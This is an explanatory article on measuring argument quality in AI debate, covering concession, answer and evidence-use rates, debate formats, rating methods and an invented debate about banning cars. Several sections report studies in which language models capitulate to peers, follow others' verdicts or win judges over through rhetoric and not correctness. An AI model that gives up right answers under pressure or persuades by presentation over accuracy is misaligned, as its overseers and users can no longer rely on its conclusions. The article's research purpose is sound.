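# Measuring argument quality in AI debate by concessions, answers to the other side and use of evidence

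## What the three indicators are and what they are meant to show

In AI debate, two or more language models argue about a question in writing, usually in front of a judge, the person or model that reads the debate and decides who won or which answer is correct. An evaluator can't tell from the verdict how well either side argued, because a model can win with a weak case if its opponent's is weaker, or lose after defending a hopeless position about as well as anyone could. To measure argument quality, an evaluator can check the transcript for how often a debater concedes, how much of the other side's case it answers, and how well it uses evidence.

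Each of these counts is an indicator, which means that an evaluator takes it as a sign of a quality nobody can observe directly. Here that quality is argumentative capability, the ability to support a position and defend it against objections. A coder, which can be a person or a model, produces the counts by labeling passages of the transcript, for example as concessions. Unlike a judge, a coder doesn't have to decide who won.

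### Why researchers make models debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) originally proposed debate as a way for a person to supervise an AI system that knows more than the person does. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can weigh it once an agent mentions it. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

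Two rules of this game fit poorly with the indicators. An agent that switches its argument loses, so if the first agent had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, Bali should have won. An agent can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they fail to answer. A count of answered points follows the competitive debaters' rule, so it would give a lower score to a model that plays the 2018 game exactly as its designers intended.

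Other researchers use debate to improve the models' answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes this work as having several models exchange arguments before they produce a final answer, in the hope that they will challenge one another's reasoning. No model has to defend a side, and changing position is part of the purpose.

Debate can also be used to compare models. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) set nine models against each other on 25 topics, with GPT-4 as judge. Each pair debated each topic twice, swapping roles the second time, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. The resulting ranking was close to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The distance between the two rankings was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1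 means reversed.

### Assigned sides, open positions and consultancy

In an assigned-side debate, the experimenter tells each model which position to defend, regardless of which answer it would otherwise give. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used this design, mostly with human debaters. Two debaters who had read a story defended rival answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong, before a judge who saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) went further than assigning a side and instructed debaters that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement". The absence of concessions in such a transcript is mostly evidence that the model followed its instructions.

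In an open-position debate, each model starts from its own answer and may change it. The 2018 game falls between the two forms because the agents choose which answer to argue for, and may choose the same one, but gain nothing by changing their answer later.

Consultancy is a comparison condition in which one model argues for one answer and no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues had their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and doubled its length limit so that the judge could read as much per round as in a debate. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on which side the consultant is assigned. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the two model judges became more accurate when the consultant argued for the truth and less accurate when it misled them. Use of evidence is the only one of the three indicators that applies to consultancy, because the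 consultant has no opponent to answer or concede to.

### An invented debate

The following debate and its seven sources, E1 to E7, are invented. In this assigned-side debate, model A defends the motion that cities should ban private cars from their centres, and model B opposes it. Each gives an opening speech and then one reply. The table splits the opening speeches into points, which are claims that can each be answered separately. A coder counts concessions and answers by point.

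| Point | Wording in the opening speech | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| A1, air quality | "A ban cleans the air. One city's monitors recorded less nitrogen dioxide in the year after its ban." | E1, a municipal air report |
| A2, road deaths | "It saves lives. Deaths on the streets inside the zone fell once the cars had gone." | E2, a police casualty table |
| A3, shop revenue | "It helps shops. Traders in a car-free centre took more money a year later than before." | E3, a retail survey |
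| A4, faster buses | "It speeds up the buses, which no longer queue behind cars." | E4, a bus operator's journey-time study |
| B1, disabled access | "Some disabled people can reach the centre only by car, and a ban shuts them out." | none |
| B2, costs to tradespeople | "Tradespeople who carry their tools by car will lose hours or pay for permits, and their customers will foot the bill." | E6, a trade association's survey |
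| B3, displaced traffic | "The cars do not vanish. They move to the streets around the zone, where people also live." | E7, a traffic model |

B replies first and starts with air quality: "That city replaced its diesel buses in the same year, and the report does not separate the two effects." On shop revenue, B objects that "the survey covers only shops that were still trading a year later, so the ones that closed are missing." B then says only, "A also talks about buses, and everybody would like a faster bus," and does not mention road deaths.

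A's reply opens with disabled access: "B is right about people who depend on a car. I accept the point, and a ban should exempt them." On displaced traffic, A answers that "traffic on the surrounding streets rose for two months and was back at its old level by the end of the year," and cites a traffic count (E5). A does not mention tradespeople.

### Where the indicators sit in argument quality

Theories of what makes an argument good go back to Aristotle and pull in different directions. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, sorted them into three sides:

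- The logical side is cogency. A cogent argument has premises worthy of belief, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to draw it.
- The rhetorical side is effectiveness, which means persuading the target audience.
- The dialectical side is reasonableness. Reasonable argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and part of that is rebutting the counter-arguments that the author can anticipate.

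Use of evidence belongs mainly under logic. It is measured by the evidence support rate, the share of cited items that exist and contain what the debater says they contain. A source that passes this test gives the reader a reason to believe a premise, but it does much less to show that the premise is sufficient for the conclusion. For example, E1 could be a real report with exactly the figures A describes, and B's objection about the diesel buses would still stand. Citations also have a rhetorical effect, because they make the speaker look credible.

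The answer rate, which belongs under dialectic, is the share of an opponent's points to which a debater gives a reply that addresses their content. A dropped point is one that the debater never answers, as B never answers A2. Theorists have trouble saying how many objections the writer of a single essay should answer, because the possible objections are endless. In a debate, the objections to answer are the ones the opponent raises. The contrast shows in the 304 short texts from debate websites that Wachsmuth and colleagues analysed. Their annotators rated how well each text rebutted counter-arguments and gave 231 texts the lowest of three scores and only one the highest, because few of the writers had rebutted anything.

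Concessions are also dialectical, but a higher count is neither better nor worse in itself. An explicit concession is a statement that accepts all or part of an opponent's point. It may be a justified concession, which gives up a claim that was wrong or that the opponent's argument defeated, or a capitulation, which gives up a sound claim under pressure without a good reason. A's concession of B1 is justified because A has no good answer to the objection, and A can still defend the motion. If A had also conceded B3 despite having a sound traffic count to answer it, the number of concessions would have risen, but A would have debated worse.

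Real models sometimes fail to concede when they should, and sometimes concede when they shouldn't. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports from earlier work that models do not always revise their stance when they meet a correct counter-argument, and that an eloquent but wrong model can sway others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o on exam questions about which the copies disagreed. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer on reflection, without seeing anything from its peers. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, the copy switched to a peer's answer after seeing where the others stood. These switches included corrections, new errors and moves from one wrong answer to another. A simple count of changes of mind would not distinguish between these switches, or separate them from changes made on reflection alone.

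Under the scoring instructions in *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), a model can earn a high mark either by changing its position and identifying the error it has corrected, or by keeping its position and specifically rebutting the criticism. Following the majority earns a low mark.

This leaves two dialectical indicators and only one logical one. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) argue that research on argument quality has generally focused on dialectic at the expense of logic, and the criticism applies here. None of the three counts measures whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A debater could answer every point, quote every source accurately, concede only where it should, and still reason badly from one step to the next.

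### Arguing well, persuading and being right

Arguing well, persuading a judge and being correct often go together. In the scores that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81, but the same annotators scored both, so their general impression of each text may have influenced both scores.

Persuasiveness and argument quality can also diverge within a single model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held, but that defending the opposite position could lead them to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. Evaluators who go by verdicts could therefore disagree with those who rate the arguments about which position a model argues better.

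Argument quality is separate from correctness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical presentation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Moniri and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their ranking. With a weak judge, the model that best convinces the judge of its factual accuracy may win, even if it is not the more accurate one. Models seem to be good at presentation. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) put Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, through 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate, and their ratings gave the model a win rate of 51.2%. They generally scored it above the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and level with them on convincingness, evidence and originality.

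The practical remedy is to measure each thing separately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did this for political conversations, separately measuring how many claims a model made, participants' attitudes afterwards and the accuracy of the claims. In the invented debate, an evaluator can check correctness only for single claims, such as whether the shops took more money, because the question of whether cities should ban cars has no answer key.

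### Validity and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is said to measure. (Logicians also call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, which is a different use of the word.)

Judges can score replies consistently without scoring them accurately. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) studied model judges that scored replies from debate systems with access to retrieved documents. The strongest judges agreed closely with one another, but their consensus differed most from the official scores on whether a reply was factually correct and supported by the evidence. They could agree that a reply looked convincing when the documents did not support it.

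Raters have trouble agreeing on the quality of an argument as a whole. Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Seven annotators with simple guidelines reached at most .22 on any dimension. After a thorough revision of the guidelines, three annotators scored the main collection, and the best-agreeing pair reached between .26 for emotional appeal and .51 for overall quality. Because the later figures cover only that pair, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Counting concessions, answers and sources should help because the questions are narrower, but coders will still disagree about, for example, whether B's remark about buses answers A4 or only mentions it.

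An evaluator can test the indicators' validity by planting a fault that should affect only one of them. If the evaluator deletes only B's sentence about the missing shops, B's answer rate should fall and the other two indicators should stay the same. Deleting A's answer on displaced traffic would also remove E5, so two indicators could change at once and the result would be hard to interpret.

A second test is whether an indicator agrees with other measures, such as human ratings or a judge's verdicts, but this test is only as good as the measure used for comparison. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues) found that larger models can approximate individual human ratings of debate speeches in some respects but differ substantially from humans in their overall judging behaviour. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic evaluators of human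 preference favoured common arguments and essays written by models. An indicator that agreed closely with such an evaluator might simply share these biases.

Finally, a good indicator should not depend on features unrelated to quality, most often length. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth (2020) predicted quality scores from an argument's text alone with moderate success, but warned that a length bias in the collection made the result less valid. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people, for both human and AI persuaders, and limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to the human level. A's five sources against B's two may therefore only reflect a longer speech. Length also affects the opponent's numbers. A made four points and B made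 three, so under equal word limits B has more to answer in the same space.

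## Setting up debates so that the counts can be compared

All three counts depend on the rules of the debate as well as on the models. A debater that isn't allowed to concede will make no concessions, one with 100 words per turn can answer fewer points than one with 500, and one without documents has to cite from memory. To compare models, an evaluator has to set these rules in advance and keep them the same for every model.

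### Who chooses the position

Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement, but a model will sometimes have to argue against the answer it would otherwise give. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured the effect of this. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each subjective question five times and took a model's most common answer as its own view. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas. Every pair of models debated the 145 questions the researchers kept, with each model arguing both positions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

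All four models earned higher ratings when they defended their own view, though the gap varied. When the debaters spoke in turn, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were almost equal when each defended its own view. Claude did much worse when it argued against its view, so overall o3 was rated 107.6 and Claude 6.0 on an Elo scale like the one in chess. A 100-point lead on that scale means winning about 64% of the time. The difference between two models' ratings therefore depends partly on how often each has to argue against its own view.

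The result for argument quality was the opposite. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments against the model's own view on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). These arguments were also slightly more combative: GPT-5-chat picked them as the less combative of the pair 46.4% of the time.

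The persuasion result may partly reflect the judge's own moral views. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku, the judge, gave 24 verdicts per question and on average favoured the same position in 84.5% of them, even though the models had swapped sides. If Haiku shares the debaters' moral views, a model defending its own view is also defending the judge's, and some of its advantage does not come from how it argues. The quality result also rests on one model evaluator, which saw only the question and the two arguments, so it could prefer an argument that seemed well supported but had no sources to check.

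A model may cite more evidence and attack its opponent more just because of the side it is on. An evaluator can allow for this by asking each model for its view before the debate, then reporting the counts separately for debates in which it argued for that view and those in which it argued against it.

Letting models choose their positions doesn't guarantee that they will defend what they believe. In the same study, models switched sides much more often if, before choosing, they read a description of the judge that was written to conflict with their own view.

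Letting models choose their own positions also leaves fewer debates to code. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked pairs of models to assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum. Depending on the pair, 53% to 66% of the debates ended immediately because both models gave the same verdict. Concession rates for different pairs therefore come from different sets of disputes.

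### Permission to concede

One line in the prompt can determine the number of concessions before a debate starts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, and the researchers told them on every turn not to concede. They also required each debater to argue from an assigned general belief and never assume the opposing one. They feared that without this second rule, models trained to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and express it in different words.

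These rules make sense for a study of whether debate improves judges' accuracy, but counting concessions in such debates would measure only whether Opus 4.5 followed the rules.

The answer rate has a similar problem. The same prompt included instructions for debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's arguments and to counter criticism of their own. An evaluator can't fairly compare the answer rate of a model given these instructions with that of a model instructed only to make its case.

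Less drastic changes in wording can also affect how often models change their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's standard prompt told models to prioritize reaching the correct verdict, and to change their own if necessary but not just for the sake of agreement. Deleting the passage about goals had no effect on how often models changed their verdicts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all changed their verdicts more often when the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness. The rate fell when the prompt told the models to concentrate on convincing the opponent.

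GPT-4.1 still changed its verdict much less often than the other two models when the prompt gave agreement equal weight, although its rate rose the most sharply. This is some evidence that a ranking of models can hold across prompts even when the rates change. The models did not agree more often under this prompt. They seem to have changed their verdicts without converging, so counting verdict changes is a poor substitute for counting explicit concessions.

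For a concession count to be informative, the prompt should permit concessions without asking for them. It would be reasonable to start with a line such as "You may accept an opposing point if you think it is correct, and you can do so without giving up your side." Rerunning some debates with different wording would show how much the count depends on that line.

### Turns and length limits

Every turn adds points to answer, but the other side has no chance to answer those raised at the end. In the invented debate about banning cars, B's reply raised new objections to the air report and the retail survey. A could have answered both in the next turn but didn't. In that turn, A also introduced a traffic count, which B had no turn left to challenge.

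The answer rate should include only points that the opponent had a later turn to answer. Otherwise, a coder who treats every unanswered claim as dropped would penalise a debater who had no turn left to reply. If the rules also count unanswered points as conceded, the coder would also record a false concession.

The counts also depend on the type of turn. An opening speech written without seeing the other side's case can't contain answers to it, so including that speech in an average per turn makes the debater look evasive. If closing speeches may not introduce new arguments, they raise the count of answers but not the count of new points. A round of direct questions will probably draw out concessions that a debater would have avoided in a speech. Comparing totals across formats with different mixes of turns would therefore be misleading, even if the number of turns is the same.

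Length limits affect which points a debater chooses to answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* allowed 100 words per turn, and the study of models' own beliefs allowed about 200. A debater that answers four points in 100 words has 25 words for each and none for its own case. It might do better to answer only the two that matter, and its lower answer rate would then reflect good judgment. With 1,000 words it could answer every point, so a high answer rate would be less impressive.

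Debaters may not keep to the length they are asked for, so the evaluator should measure the turns and either reject the long ones or report how long the turns were. Giving counts per 100 words beside the raw totals also helps.

### The choice of motions

On a lopsided motion, the debater with the weaker side has more to concede and fewer good replies, however well it argues. One way to avoid such motions is to choose questions that already divide people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen started with 3,272 Reddit posts and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. The posts dated from the first three months of 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. On a well-known motion, such as banning cars from city centres, a model could repeat familiar arguments on both sides and seem better at constructing a case than it is.

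The wording of the motion also needs testing, because if a model's position depends on phrasing, an evaluator can't tell whether the model was arguing for or against its own view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* started with 300 questions and discarded the 155 on which at least one model changed its answer when the question was paraphrased.

Every pair of models should debate the same list of motions. Otherwise a model could get a low concession rate because its motions were easy to defend.

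### Access to sources

Neither study gave debaters privileged access to the right answer or to a source text, so what a debater cited depended on what it could recall. The evidence support rate then partly measures memory and partly whether a model avoids citing what it doesn't remember properly. If debaters can search the web, the rate also depends on the search tool and on what was online on the day of the debate.

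The counts are easiest to compare when both sides receive the same fixed packet of documents, and the coder can check each citation against it. In the invented debate, the evaluator would give A and B all seven sources before the opening speeches. B could then see the traffic count that A later uses against it, and might decide not to rely on its traffic model. But the debaters then don't have to find evidence themselves, so the evidence count measures only how well they use material that someone else has found.

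With any of these arrangements, the evaluator should say whether debaters must cite sources. Requiring citations will increase the number of citations, and possibly the number of bad ones.

### Whether debaters see each other's latest turn

In a simultaneous round, both debaters write at once and read each other's turns afterwards. In a sequential round, the second speaker reads the first speaker's turn before writing, which gives it an extra chance to attack, and it also has the last word if the debate ends there.

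Speaking order can decide who wins a debate. In the sequential debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, an unbiased judge choosing between equally good debaters would have given the second speaker about 145 wins out of 290 for each pairing. The second speaker won far more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini. The format also affected the bottom of the ranking. GPT-4o finished last in the sequential debates, just behind Gemini, but finished clearly ahead of Gemini in the simultaneous ones.

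The order of turns can also change how readily a model gives way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran up to four rounds per dispute in each format. These are the shares of disputes in which each model changed its first verdict in the simultaneous debates:

| Pair | Verdict changes |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
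| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

By these numbers, GPT-4.1 hardly ever gives way, but it seems to do so more often when it speaks second in a sequential debate. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of disputes ended in the first round with both in agreement, compared with only 40% ending in the first round when GPT-4.1 spoke first. The two had agreed on 66.1% of disputes when neither could see the other's verdict.

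GPT-4.1 was evidently following Claude in many cases, but a count of changed verdicts would miss this because a model that agrees in its first turn has no earlier verdict to change.

The researchers used a statistical model to separate each AI's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow the others, controlling for the dispute and each AI's general preferences among verdicts. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given the same one in the previous round, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 for Gemini. Each other AI that had already given a verdict in the current round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same one by 9.2. The figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. It was about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, so DeepSeek tended to avoid a verdict it had just seen.

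The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer reasoning models have since replaced the main three, so these effects may be larger or smaller in new experiments. But the effects differ so much between models that an evaluator can't correct for turn order with the same adjustment for every model. Simultaneous turns are safer for comparing models. If the turns have to be sequential, each model should speak first equally often.

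### A worked design: the LLM Debate Benchmark

Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark combines several of these choices. Each debate has ten turns, and two models debate every motion twice, swapping sides the second time. A panel of three models judges the debates, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. The judges also give rubric scores, which the benchmark uses only as diagnostics, not in the ranking. An evaluator could treat the three indicators the same way, because including them in the ranking would make it impossible to test whether good arguers win.

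The June 2026 snapshot had 1,569 rated matchups. Agreement between judges on the winner was about 0.58 with ties included and 0.85 without them. The judges apparently disagreed more about whether a debate had a winner than about who it was. Two judges who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so the 0.85 should be compared with 0.5, not with zero. The correlation between the judges' winning margins was only about 0.43, so the size of a win is much less dependable than the choice of winner.

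### How Bradley-Terry ratings and side swaps work

The Bradley-Terry model gives each debater a positive number, its strength, and uses the strengths to predict who will win:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A's chance of winning is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 and B's is 0.25. Strengths of 6 and 2 would give the same chances, because only the ratio matters. The evaluator typically estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the observed results most probable. A model can be rated without having met every other model, as long as a chain of opponents connects it to the others.

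Elo ratings express the same idea on a logarithmic scale, where a strength ratio of 3 to 1 is a gap of about 191 points. In the simultaneous debates of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, o3's rating was 110.7 and Gemini's was −88.3. That 199-point gap corresponds to a 76% chance of o3 beating Gemini, and o3 won 80% of the time. The two figures differ slightly because each model's single rating has to fit its results against every opponent.

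Strength in this sense means success with a particular panel of judges. It will include any advantage that comes from the motion unless the evaluator balances the sides. Suppose that a motion favours whoever argues for it by multiplying that debater's strength by 3. The table shows A's chance of winning on each side:

| Strengths of A and B | Motion | A argues for | A argues against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
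| 1 and 1 | Fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | Favours "for" | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 and 1 | Fair | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 1 | Favours "for" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With equal debaters, swapping sides completely removes the motion's advantage. Without the swap, A would look three times as strong as B just because it had the easier side. With unequal debaters, the swap still treats both fairly, but a lopsided motion hides some of the difference between them, lowering the stronger debater's average win rate from 0.75 to 0.70. Adding a term for the side to the Bradley-Terry model recovers the true strength ratio of 3 to 1. But if the easier side always wins, each model wins one debate in every pair, and the evaluator learns nothing about the models even with the added term.

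Swapping sides also makes the indicators easier to compare. Model A conceded the point about disabled access while defending the ban. If the same objection comes up when model B defends the ban in the return debate, a coder can compare how the two models handled it. If a model has its own view, it also argues once for that view and once against it.

If A speaks first in both debates, B keeps the benefit of speaking second even after they swap sides. The evaluator can avoid this by having the same side open both debates, so that A and B each speak first once. The order in which a judge reads the arguments needs a separate check. In a simultaneous debate, the evaluator can show the judge the same arguments in reverse order, but reversing a sequential debate would put replies before the points they answer.

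The number of debates per model also matters. Michigan Engineering (2025) reports that researchers used crowdsourced comparisons of models to test whether ranking systems matched results they had held back. Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, which is used in e-sports, tended to give the most consistent results, especially when the numbers were uneven.

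The LLM Debate Benchmark has between 16 and 138 matchups per model. If matchups are independent and a model wins about half of them, the standard error of its win rate is 12.5 percentage points after 16 matchups and 4.3 after 138. If two models next to each other in the ranking have very different numbers of matchups, one position is much less certain than the other.

### Settings to publish beside a score

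Anyone who publishes one of the three counts, or a ranking based on verdicts, should include these settings:

- The exact debaters and judges, with model versions, sampling settings and complete prompts. The prompts should show what the debaters could read about conceding, answering and citing.
- Who chose the positions, and how often each model argued against its own view.
- The number, type and order of turns, and whether debaters could see the opponent's current turn.
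- The length limit, how the evaluator enforced it, and the average length of each model's turns.
- The full list of motions, how the evaluator selected them, and how often each side won.
- The sources available to each debater, and whether citing them was compulsory.
- Which points counted towards the answer rate, especially those from the final turns.
- Whether models swapped sides and speaking order, and whether judges saw the arguments in both orders.
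- The number of debates per model, the treatment of ties, the rating method and the uncertainty around each result.

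## Counting concessions and judging whether they were justified

A debater can openly accept an opponent's point, leave it unanswered, change its own answer, or report less confidence than it had at the start. Evaluators have counted each of these as a concession, but a debater can do any one without the others. A concession rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which of the four it includes and what the denominator is.

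### Four counts and their denominators

The explicit concession rate uses the opponent's points as its unit:

$$\text{explicit concession rate} = \frac{\text{opponent's points that the debater explicitly concedes}}{\text{opponent's points that the debater had a later turn to answer}}$$

A coder counts each conceded point once, even if the debater concedes it in three speeches. Conceding part of a point also counts, but the coder should note which part.

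The dropped-point rate has the same denominator:

$$\text{dropped-point rate} = \frac{\text{opponent's points that the debater never answers}}{\text{opponent's points that the debater had a later turn to answer}}$$

A debater's silence on a point is weaker evidence of agreement than an open concession. The debater may have had no answer or run out of words, or the point may have been too weak to matter. Some debating rules still treat silence as agreement, and a coder who follows them would add the rate of dropped points to the rate of open concessions.

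Changed answers make sense only in an open-position debate, where the debater has an answer of its own:

$$\text{changed-answer rate} = \frac{\text{debates in which the last answer differs from the first}}{\text{debates in which the debater gave a first answer and could change it}}$$

Some researchers divide the number of concessions by the number of turns instead of the number of debates. A model that changes its answer once in a four-turn debate has a concession rate of 100% per debate but 25% per turn, so the two rates aren't comparable.

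For the last count, the evaluator asks the debater for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end:

$$\text{confidence-fall rate} = \frac{\text{debates in which the last rating is lower than the first}}{\text{debates with both ratings}}$$

The average change is worth reporting too, because a fall of 1 point and a fall of 40 count equally in this rate. The question also has to specify whether the model is rating how likely its position is to be right or how likely it is to win the debate, since a debater with a sound case may be sure that it is right and still expect to lose.

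### Coding the invented debate

In the invented debate about banning cars, A conceded B's point about disabled access (B1), dropped the one about costs to tradespeople (B2) and answered the one about displaced traffic (B3). B answered A's points about air quality (A1) and shop revenue (A3), dropped those about road deaths (A2) and faster buses (A4), and conceded nothing.

| Count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
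| Explicit concessions | 1 of 3 (33%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Dropped points | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Both together | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

B appears to have conceded nothing if only explicit concessions count, but it conceded half of A's case if unanswered points count too. Neither debater has a changed-answer rate because the experimenter assigned the sides, and nobody asked them for confidence ratings.

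B neither conceded nor answered A4, the claim that a ban speeds up the buses, though this code is debatable. A coder might take B's remark that "everybody would like a faster bus" as a partial concession, but B accepted only that faster buses are desirable.

The result also depends on which points the coder lists. The table covers only the opening speeches. If the coder adds the two objections from B's reply that A left unanswered, A's explicit rate falls to 1 of 5 and its combined rate rises to 4 of 5.

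### Why the rate has no fixed good direction

An ideal debater would concede exactly the points it couldn't honestly answer, so the right concession rate depends on the opponent's objections. Conceding one of three objections, a rate of 33%, is too low if all three are unanswerable and too high if all three are feeble. A debater may also concede nothing only because its prompt forbade conceding.

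To get around this, a coder could mark which of the opponent's points deserve a concession before reading the reply. The evaluator can then report two more numbers:

$$\text{justified share} = \frac{\text{justified concessions}}{\text{all explicit concessions}}$$

$$\text{share of due concessions made} = \frac{\text{justified concessions}}{\text{points that deserved a concession}}$$

Suppose the coder decides that A has no good answer on either disabled access or costs to tradespeople. A conceded only the point about disabled access, so its justified share is 1 of 1, but it made only 1 of the 2 concessions that were due. Both numbers are necessary because a debater can get a perfect justified share by making one justified concession and refusing all others, or make every due concession by conceding everything.

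### Tactical concessions and persuasion

A debater may also concede a minor point tactically, to protect its main one. ICAR's *Concession*, a dictionary entry from a French linguistics laboratory, compares such a move to an "orderly retreat", possibly made in the hope that the opponent will concede something else.

A concession can be tactical whether or not it is justified. A's justified concession on disabled access was also tactical, because an exemption leaves the rest of the ban in place. Conceding the point about displaced traffic just to seem fair-minded would have been a tactical capitulation.

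Scholars of rhetoric have long held that concessions make a speaker more persuasive. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan tested this in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), using data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to comments that succeed. The data paired each set of replies that earned a delta with a losing set from the same discussion, as similar as possible in topic.

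In their definition, an argumentative concession occurs when one speaker makes a point and another acknowledges that it is valid, then asserts something that may conflict with it. Concessions are difficult to find automatically because the word "concede" appeared only 21 times in the data, while "but" appeared more than 10,000 times and often did not mark a concession. Experts labelled 1,000 uses of "but", "though", "however" and "while", and crowdworkers labelled another 2,440.

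Concessions turned out to be almost equally common in winning and losing comments. A classifier trained on the labels gave the same result, but it was weak, with an F1 score of 46.0% on the test set. (F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the real concessions and raises few false alarms.)

The definition may have weakened any measured effect because it includes openings such as "I like your post, but", which praise the other person without accepting any particular claim. The forum also bans rudeness, so winners and losers may be about equally courteous.

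*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) found the opposite using data that the same researchers had collected from the same forum. Freeborn and colleagues had language models label replies for ten strategies and then predicted which replies would earn a delta. "Conceding and compromising" had the largest positive coefficient, +0.86, followed by building empathy at +0.39. Challenging the other person's assumptions had a coefficient of −0.37.

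The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Freeborn and colleagues also counted compromise and the search for common ground, so their category is much broader than the three moves. Models did most of the labelling, with limited human oversight. The regression shows only an association, which could arise because people concede more readily to posters who already seem open to persuasion.

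Even if tactical concessions persuade, that isn't a reason to score them as good argument. Musi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which readers gave higher quality ratings to texts that presented and rebutted the other side, but adding a concession before the rebuttal did not raise the ratings further.

### Correction and capitulation

When a question has a known right answer, an evaluator can divide changed answers into corrections, which give up a wrong answer, and capitulations, which give up a right one:

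$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers that the model gives up}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

$$\text{capitulation rate} = \frac{\text{right first answers that the model gives up}}{\text{right first answers}}$$

Suppose models P and Q each debate 100 questions with two possible answers. Each model starts with the right answer in 50 debates and the wrong answer in the other 50, and each changes its answer in 20 of the 100 debates.

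| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Corrections | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Capitulations | 2 of 50 (4%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Right answers at the end | 66 | 34 |

The changed-answer rate is the same for both, although debate took P from 50 right answers to 66 and Q from 50 to 34.

The separate denominators matter when a model usually starts out right. A model that starts with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, then corrects 9 of the wrong ones and abandons 9 of the right ones, still ends with 90 right. It has corrected 90% of its errors and abandoned only 10% of its right answers, but the equal number of corrections and capitulations might suggest that it changes its mind at random.

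When there are more than two possible answers, a model can swap one wrong answer for another. The evaluator should report those swaps separately, because they don't make the model more accurate.

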